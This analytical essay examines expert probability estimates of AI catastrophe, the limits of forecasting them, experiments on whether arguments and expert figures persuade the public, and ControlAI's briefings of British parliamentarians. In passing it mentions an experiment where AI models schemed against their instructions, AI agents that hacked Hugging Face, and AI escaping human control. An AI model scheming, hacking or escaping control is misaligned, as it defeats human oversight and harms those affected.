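A reader's comment under their essay raises a problem that better theory wouldn't solve. Officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't get that from a single overall probability. If everyone were sure that governments would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the overall chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. An estimate for AI similarly combines the danger with a guess about how well people will respond to it.

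Conditional forecasts can deal with this. The 2025 study of AI and epidemics, for example, compared the risk with and without specific safeguards. Some errors also matter less in such comparisons, since an expert who overstates both risks threefold still gets their ratio right.

### Skill that no record can show

In discussing the third kind of justification, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, but G never gives an answer below 1%, so G would call a one-in-a-million event 1% likely. They calculate that you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of F having the better record under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect in practice that G exaggerates rare risks.

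Those totals are so large partly because F and G are answering different questions, so their luck is independent. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with either rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, and a big forecasting project could manage that. The number rises again for smaller probabilities, and detecting a forecaster who never goes below one in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that.

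The argument also doesn't exempt forecasters who give the highest estimates from scrutiny. If a forecaster correctly gives 30 unrelated events a 20% chance each, the chance that none of them happens is about one in 800. Forecasters who habitually exaggerate to 20% can therefore be caught quite quickly, but it is hard to detect one who exaggerates from one in a million to 1%.

Neither kind of record necessarily shows skill at forecasting AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecast, because skill at predicting elections has nothing to do with aliens.

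Defenders of forecasting reply that people can at least score forecasts on nearer-term questions about AI. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for unique events can be useful to policy. One reason, according to a summary posted under the essay, is that they show who has consistently been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are worthwhile, but they don't think the skill carries over to forecasting catastrophe. The first scores from the 2022 tournament support them, because they showed no link between how accurate forecasters were and how worried they were.

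Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, such as those on the AIRO dashboard, because people will observe some of these and may learn about larger ones from them. The asteroid estimate works in roughly this way, but the result depends heavily on how quickly frequency falls with size. Suppose an AI accident that kills 50 people happens once a decade. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, the yearly chance of one that kills 800 million is about six in a billion. If accidents ten times as deadly are only half as common, that chance is about one in 1,500.

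Records could eventually show how the frequency of small AI accidents falls as their severity increases. Extrapolating that trend to an event that kills 800 million people makes sense only if the same process causes both small and large accidents, as it does for asteroid impacts. A self-driving car that hits a child and an AI system that escapes human control may have very little in common.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

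Even a calculation as good as the asteroid one comes from an argument that could contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. To get the probability that anyone actually cares about, you have to include the case where it isn't:

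P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

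A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

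They suggest judging an argument in three parts: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. Someone who is 98% sure of the theory, 98% sure of the model if the theory holds, and 99% sure of the arithmetic should be 95% sure of the whole:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 95%

Now take a sceptic whose argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%. The sceptic is 95% confident in it, and would put the chance at 2% if it turned out to be wrong:

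0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.11%

The result is 11 times the original estimate, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 5% chance of error. It also depends heavily on the 2% estimate the sceptic would adopt on finding a mistake. If that figure were 0.1%, the result would be 0.015%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be if it were, and conclude that anyone who allows for error properly has to guess.

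*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It puts the chance that the safety assessment is wrong at around one in ten or one in a hundred, and says that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the danger. The actual danger could be lower, because an error in the assessment doesn't make the collider dangerous.

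Adding a second, independent argument helps a sceptic more than trying to make one argument nearly certain, because it reduces the chance that every argument fails. Some sceptics in the 2022 tournament thought AI progress would stall, and others thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. If a sceptic has two unrelated arguments like these, each 95% likely to hold and each enough on its own for an estimate of 0.01%, there is only a 0.25% chance that both fail. If the estimate is 2% when both fail, the overall probability falls to 0.015%.

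The formula treats high estimates in the same way. Suppose a pessimist's argument gives a 50% chance of catastrophe. An official who has read it thinks it has a 30% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%:

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 15%

The official's doubt cuts the pessimist's figure by more than two-thirds, to 15%, but that is still higher than most panels' estimates. To get below 1%, the official would have to give the argument less than a 2% chance of being right.

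That argument for taking high estimates seriously looks powerful, but it is easy to abuse. Anyone can invent a chain of reasoning that ends in a 50% chance of doom and demand that sceptics give it at least 2%. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to assigning a strong claim a probability of 1% or so, offering little new evidence for it, and relying on the enormous stakes to make the case. It says an initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before it gets even 1%. That seems right, and it applies equally to the 2% in the sceptic's calculation.

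Officials should also avoid making the correction twice. A panel member who answers 0.12% may already have raised the estimate to allow for mistakes. Before adjusting an estimate, an official has to ask whether it is the result of one argument or the person's final opinion. Panels seldom record which it is, although Lohn's proposal to state evidence and ignorance separately would help.

### Wrong, uninformative, or no reason to act

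People who dismiss a high estimate often treat three different conclusions as the same: that the number is wrong, that it is uninformative, and that the risk needs no action.

To show that Hubinger's 10% is wrong, a critic needs a reason to think the risk is lower or higher. Huang's complaint that the estimate isn't scientific is not such a reason, because a guess can be right. Narayanan and Kapoor give some reasons to suspect that estimates run high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They don't discuss reasons for underestimation, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be fair in politics, but finding out which way the estimates are biased requires considering reasons for both.

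One of their reasons is also weaker than it looks. They say that unsure forecasters have an incentive to answer near the top of their range, because some scoring rules penalize a near-zero answer very severely if the event happens. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible would do best to answer 2.8%, the average. This is higher than three of the four values, but it is the correct probability for a person with those doubts, not an exaggeration.

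Their arguments give much stronger support to the conclusion that the numbers are uninformative. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, with no way to tell who was right. Readers also disagree about what a given figure means. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is about a thousand times higher than the figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

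Calling the estimates "uninformative" is still too strong. If every expert and superforecaster in the tournament had answered one in a billion, most people would have found that reassuring, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably have quoted it. If low answers would have been some evidence of safety, the actual answers must be some evidence of danger, however weak. They show that many people who have thought about the question can't rule out the catastrophe, but they don't justify a cost-benefit calculation whose conclusion changes between 1% and 3%.

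The argument does not support the conclusion that governments need not act, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject that conclusion. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. That second claim is itself a forecast about extinction, with no reference class, tested theory or track record to support it. Another reader asked under their essay whether uncertainty in both directions means governments should also check that their policies would be good ones if the risk turned out to be high.

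Some measures can be justified without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help to stop ordinary terrorists even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen, and would help more if it did. Banning the release of downloadable AI models is harder to defend without an estimate, because a ban would heavily burden the people who use them and may achieve little if the danger is small. A government that wants such a ban has to explain why it thinks the danger is large, and citing the median estimate from a panel of experts won't be enough.

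## Experiments on whether arguments change the public's estimates

Campaigners can also use experts' estimates and the arguments behind them to try to persuade the public. Only a few experiments have tested whether this works, and most measured people's concern or willingness to act rather than their estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

### One argument at a time

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the texts were arguments that AI is dangerous, based on reasons such as the speed of change, catastrophic tools in human hands and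 expert opinion. The eleventh was a control, an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

Of the 500 people in the main round, about 100 (20%) raised their estimates, about 75 (15%) lowered them and the other 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points across the ten real arguments. If people had been changing their answers at random, a split between rises and falls at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so it isn't certain that the arguments raised estimates at all. The music text was the third worst at raising estimates but was rated third most compelling, presumably because it was a good argument about music.

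AI Impacts first ran a version that listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw it, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. Despite the smaller sample, this is stronger evidence that arguments and counterarguments together lower estimates than the responses from 500 people are that arguments alone raise them. However, the two versions ran in separate rounds, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the results.

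The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some used a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were for less than 1% and for 1% to 5%, which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. In the 2022 tournament, having the public give odds instead of percentages had a far larger effect.

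### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have changed people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the subject with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions.

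In the survey, people answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their answers are therefore conditional forecasts, and are probably higher than they would have been without that assumption. People chose from seven bands, the lowest being under 5%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

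Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because it can only move by a whole band. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
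|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about the subject. It suggests that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, but people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might conclude that they had known very little before, which would by itself produce some of this pattern. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as weak evidence.

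A split of 29 to six is too uneven to be chance, so something that evening raised people's answers. Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the increase the argument caused. People who have listened to a speaker for an hour may feel pressure to agree, and anonymous polling only partly removes it. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if they were less impressed than those who answered both, leaving them out made the event look more persuasive than it was.

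The audience was also unusual. Before the event, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only about six didn't agree, so the study provides very little evidence about people who dismiss the risk.

Kestin raised counterarguments with Soares, such as the idea that language models may be good at understanding human goals because they learn from human writing. Estimates rose anyway, unlike in the AI Impacts test. One possible reason is that Soares could answer the objections, whereas the AI Impacts participants read objections last and saw no reply to them.

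### Studies with a control group

Some earlier studies of news coverage had the same weakness as the Harvard one. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people saw an item from the *Economist*. *Paper Summary* describes a similar study of Americans and Dutch people. Everyone in that study answered questions before and after seeing a news item, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

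Randomised experiments have found smaller effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

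The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

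In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. This wording was ambiguous, because someone can think AI capable of killing everyone while thinking it very unlikely to happen. They noticed this afterward and asked about likelihood separately in the later experiments. They also found no consistent sign that the headlines made people less concerned about immediate harms, which is evidence against Shendruk's worry that talk of extinction is a distraction.

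A whole article may have more effect than a few headlines. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes a master's project at Oxford that randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth was a control. One version was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

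The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most, even though readers found it less credible. Of its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe within five or ten years showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence so far that reading an argument can raise the public's estimates. But the project used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain why the articles' effects differed. Johanna also warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

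### Getting people to act

Campaigners usually want people to do something, such as sign a petition, and people may do that without changing their estimates. A parent who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% might still sign a petition about children and chatbots. Someone whose estimate has risen from 1% to 10% might sign nothing because they think nobody can prevent extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would move people to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in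 most demographic groups.

That ranking doesn't measure how many people each message would persuade. A message could persuade half the country and still come last, because respondents always have to pick a worst one. Respondents also didn't sign anything. People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own work with political action, so the winning theme seems less useful than its score suggests.

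Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which the study treated as a separate theme, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An epidemic started with AI's help is one of the main ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so the poor result applies to messages about extinction in general, not to every message about a catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and communications organisations that want stronger rules on AI. They explain their result partly by a theory that people reminded of death become defensive and reject the message, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI. The Oxford project gives some reason to doubt the theory, since the frightening article raised people's estimates and their support for a six-month pause in AI development.

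A message test also shows only what persuades people, and false messages can do that too. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI, though it respects those who sincerely fear extinction. This is a reasonable objection to choosing arguments by their scores, but it doesn't apply to researchers who start with an argument they believe and test whether anyone finds it convincing.

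### Telling people what experts think

There seems to be no good published experiment in which random groups of people see experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe, or how much the experts disagree, and then give their own probabilities. A few studies come close.

One of the eleven AI Impacts texts used expert opinion as its argument, and it was the least effective at raising estimates. A likely reason is that it implied experts put the risk at around 5%, while the median participant put it at 11%, so participants who trusted experts had reason to lower their estimates. But with 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people would have read each one, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

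Warnings from famous people may persuade only some of the public. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and Engagious found that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". News of the incident was spreading in the weeks between the two rounds, which may explain part of the effect. The results still suggest that an event can persuade people who don't care what AI executives predict.

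Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested forecasts about AI's effect on jobs. They randomly told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, but earlier dates didn't generally cause more concern than later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read about rapid progress predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner. They seem to have accepted part of the forecast without changing what they wanted the government to do.

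*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments with messages about agreement among scientists. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by making people think more scientists agreed. But the messages were about AI's benefits, so the experiments can't show how people would respond to a warning.

### The comparison with climate change

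Researchers have studied messages about expert agreement on climate change much more thoroughly. The largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), had 10,527 participants. At the start, their estimates of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are changing the climate were on average 12 percentage points too low. One group then read that the share is 97%, and a control group read something unrelated.

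The table gives the effect of that message in standard deviations. The last column shows the percentile to which the message would move a person who started at the 50th percentile, if opinions follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect | New percentile |
|---|---|---|
| What share of scientists agree | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54th |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52nd |
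| Worry about it | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

People readily changed their views of what scientists think, but their own beliefs changed at most about a fifth as much. There was weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support for public action. Another group also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but this didn't make them more worried or more supportive of action.

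*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combines nine studies of 12,975 people and finds that such messages do increase support for action, through small changes in belief and worry. That result assumes that each change causes the next, whereas Većkalov and colleagues directly compared support between randomly assigned groups. Both results are compatible with a very small effect.

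There are reasons to expect a message about AI to have even less effect. Nearly all climate scientists agree on a fact, while AI experts' estimates run from near zero to above one half. Većkalov and colleagues note that even a little perceived disagreement among scientists can weaken a message, and an honest message about AI would have to report a lot of disagreement. Many people also underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so learning the true level makes them more concerned. The AI Impacts participants typically gave a higher estimate than the experts, so learning the experts' estimates would make many of them less concerned.

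AI researchers could copy the design of *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, which told people at random that either 97% or 63% of climate scientists agree, and did something similar for genetically modified food. For AI, one group could read only the median of the experts' estimates from the 2022 tournament, and another could also read how widely those estimates varied. The researchers would have to report results separately for people with low and high starting estimates, because the message could appear to have no effect on average if people at 0.01% went up and people at 20% came down.

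### People who start near zero

Unlike someone who has never thought about AI risk and so has no opinion to defend, someone who dismisses the risk may have heard the arguments and rejected them.

The Oxford project comes closest to testing people who dismiss the risk. The share of people who called existential risk "extremely low", the lowest answer on a seven-point scale, was a third as large in the group that read the frightening article as in the control group. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the article probably led about two-thirds of those who would otherwise have given the lowest answer to give a higher one. But some may have moved only from 1 to 2, and nobody checked whether they still thought so a month later. The lowest answer also combines people who had considered the risk and rejected it with people who had never thought about it.

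In studies that ask the same person twice, careless answers can also look like persuasion when the first estimate is low. In the main AI Impacts round, about 35% of people gave a different answer the second time. Someone who starts at 0% can only go up, so if 35% of the people at zero changed their answers through carelessness, they would all seem to have been persuaded. A control group of people who also start at zero would reveal this.

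The climate results are somewhat encouraging about people who distrust experts. Beliefs about what scientists think changed more among people with less trust in climate scientists, and among people on the political right, mostly because their initial beliefs were less accurate. But someone can correctly remember the experts' median estimate and still give it no weight.

Outright rejection may also be less common than it appears. In polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The organisation's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that only 23.4% of those who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought that different threats were more urgent or that AI wasn't dangerous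 yet. If these reasons are typical of everyone who disagreed, only about 6% of Americans disagree because they reject the possibility of extinction from AI.

The people known to have considered the arguments and kept a low estimate have been hard to persuade. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration and the AI researchers who read Field's short warnings hardly changed their views, but neither group resembles the general public. To study ordinary people who dismiss the risk, a researcher could recruit people who estimate it at below 1% on two occasions several weeks apart, which would exclude most careless answers. The researcher could then ask for their reasons, give a random half an argument that addresses those reasons, and question everyone again a month later.

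## Whether expert estimates change the minds of legislators and officials

Campaigners for AI regulation can also appeal directly to legislators and officials, rather than to the public. No published study seems to have tested whether legislators or officials change their own estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe after seeing an expert panel's estimate. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on related questions, surveys, a long lobbying campaign in Britain, and politicians' own explanations of their views.

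### What legislators click on

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment on legislators. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices in late 2021. Each office got one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as how a facial recognition error led police to arrest a man named Robert Williams. Others gave neutral information about AI with a fact sheet. The control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

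Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to more material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They treat the two as equally effective. Messages with an ethical framing did as well as those with a competitive one.

These are relative increases. If 3% of offices engaged with a control message, the stories would have raised that to about 4%. A click is also very weak evidence of what a legislator believes. An assistant may have clicked, and a legislator who thinks fears about AI are silly might attend a webinar to argue against them. None of the examples the researchers give concerned extinction, and the "expert information" consisted of facts about AI, not probabilities of disaster.

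Schiff and Schiff's experiment suggests that expertise has no special advantage in getting a busy office's attention. They also report that the best-resourced legislatures engaged much more than the others, so this kind of email tends to miss the legislators with the least access to advice.

### How local officials' views changed

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, city and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

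| Officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The dangers most of the officials expected by 2050 were familiar: more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%), more political polarisation (59%) and threats to US democracy (53%). In the main results, the question closest to mass catastrophe was about war between great powers, and 24% answered "don't know". About half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

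Support for regulation rose by 18 points, far too much to be sampling error, so officials' views can evidently shift within about a year. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT as an explanation but can't rule out other influences. While the second survey was running, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed the CAIS statement on extinction. The officials may have been reacting to ChatGPT, these warnings or both.

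Both studies predate the incidents of 2026 and nearly all of the panels' estimates, and party politics has since changed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisanship entered AI policymaking in US states after a start that looked bipartisan, so the jump in Republican support may not have lasted. There seems to be no newer survey of how likely officials think an AI catastrophe is.

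### Giving officials numbers instead of words

Critics of p(doom) worry that a percentage makes a guess look like science. Intelligence agencies share this worry, and many tell analysts to write "likely" instead of "65%". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make officials overconfident. The subjects were 3,017 members of the public and 407 national security officials on advanced military courses, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel.

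The officials read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or military aid. One randomly assigned group saw the analysts' probabilities in words, and the other saw them as percentages. In one version of the hostage story, for example, the hostages were either "likely" to be at the suspected location or had a 65% chance of being there. Everyone then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

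People who saw percentages tended to be less keen to act and more interested in waiting, though not equally in every group. If numbers gave a false sense of rigour, the opposite should have happened.

| Group | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, all scenarios | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 208 officials, middle hostage scenario | −0.92 |
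| 199 other officials, middle hostage scenario only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public, all scenarios | −0.45 |

Among the first 208 officials, the hostage result was the only one of nine comparisons to reach statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. But the second group of officials saw the same scenario and reacted in nearly the same way: their support for waiting also rose from 3.14 to 4.11. One possible explanation is that people take "likely" to mean more than 65%, so seeing the number lowers their estimate.

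It is unclear how this carries over to AI. The probabilities in the published examples were between 50% and 80%, far above most panels' estimates for an AI catastrophe, and people handle small probabilities much worse. The officials also had no reason to doubt the invented analysts, whereas anyone who reads about AI risk soon finds experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

Even if the effect did carry over, it could push policy in either direction. Officials who see releasing a powerful AI model as the gamble might become more reluctant to allow it, while those who see restricting a valuable industry as the gamble might wait for more evidence and, in practice, leave the companies alone.

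In a second experiment, people estimated probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who had to answer in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, and the weakest estimators suffered most. The case for giving officials numbers is therefore much stronger than the case for asking untrained officials for their own p(doom). *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found similar flaws in the judgements of 1,894 national security officials and the general public, but two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

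### ControlAI and the British parliamentarians

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, it began asking British parliamentarians for meetings. Its briefers explain the danger, usually in about 45 minutes, and then ask the politician to support a public statement.

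*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and that one in three had signed. Its sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), reports that she had held 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only. By then the campaign had over 100 supporters from both houses at Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the share of briefed lawmakers who later signed at about one in two.

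The briefings rely more on authority than probabilities. García Martínez writes that if a campaigner simply says AI could cause extinction, the politician asks how, and the campaigner has to prove it. She instead hands politicians the CAIS statement with its list of signatories and watches them notice the names. Her other material includes polls, press cuttings, an experiment in which AI models schemed against their instructions, and comparisons with the safety rules for bridges, drugs and aircraft. Her published talking points contain percentages from opinion polls but no probability of catastrophe from any panel.

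Politicians could sign with no such probability in mind. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A politician who cares only about regulation can accept the rest fairly comfortably.

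Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and a leading supporter, shows that supporters can have more than one motive. In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she talked about an existential threat to humanity. She also complained that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and said that success would include serious investment in British AI.

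### What a comparison group would have added

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) is the most detailed assessment of the campaign. It counts 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings by May 2026. Of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% went on to sign. The post discloses that its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

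The share of briefed politicians who signed, about half, doesn't measure the effect of the briefing, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. The briefing persuaded nearly half of them if none would have signed on receiving the statement by post, but fewer than one in ten if 40% would have. The campaign's figures are consistent with both possibilities.

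A good number of politicians also seem to have signed for other reasons. Even if the 48.5% rate applied to all 160 meetings, they would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so came from politicians who signed before a meeting or without one. lgonza attributes between five and ten signatures to emails from constituents. García Martínez says support spread from colleague to colleague once 40 or 50 people had signed, and that the pace of AI and visible harms such as deepfakes were also helping her case.

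The success rate seems to have risen over time, as one would expect if those outside influences mattered. One in three of the first 70, or about 23 people, signed. If the later total was 78 out of 160, then about 55 of the next 90 signed, or 61%. The briefers had also had more practice by then, and some of the first 70 may have signed late.

Like ControlAI, the campaign PauseAI talked to politicians. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for help in preparing it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

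lgonza does make a comparison, but with other campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year. This is decent evidence that ControlAI runs an efficient campaign. It can't separate the briefings from the news, and AI was in the news a great deal.

ControlAI could have run a better test with almost no extra effort. It had three people to brief some 1,400 parliamentarians, so most had to wait anyway. It could have picked the order at random, then compared signature rates among those it had invited and those still waiting. Asking parliamentarians privately for their probability of catastrophe, before the briefing and some months after, would have shown whether anyone's estimate had changed.

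Staffers and MPs who saw the draft statement told García Martínez that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". More than a hundred politicians did, so even without a comparison group, it is evident that saying it in public carried less political risk than insiders thought.

### Probabilities in the official record

When someone cites a probability in parliamentary debate, it tends to be one famous person's estimate. In January 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The peer could have cited a panel instead, but an estimate from an AI company's own chief executive is more quotable in a speech.

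Official assessments mostly describe the risk in words rather than numbers. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which many governments backed, describes expert opinion on loss of control as ranging from implausible to likely, and gives no combined figure. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the report at that year's Munich Security Conference. In the passage that García Martínez quotes, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments must consider the possibility, but he did not say how likely he thought it was.

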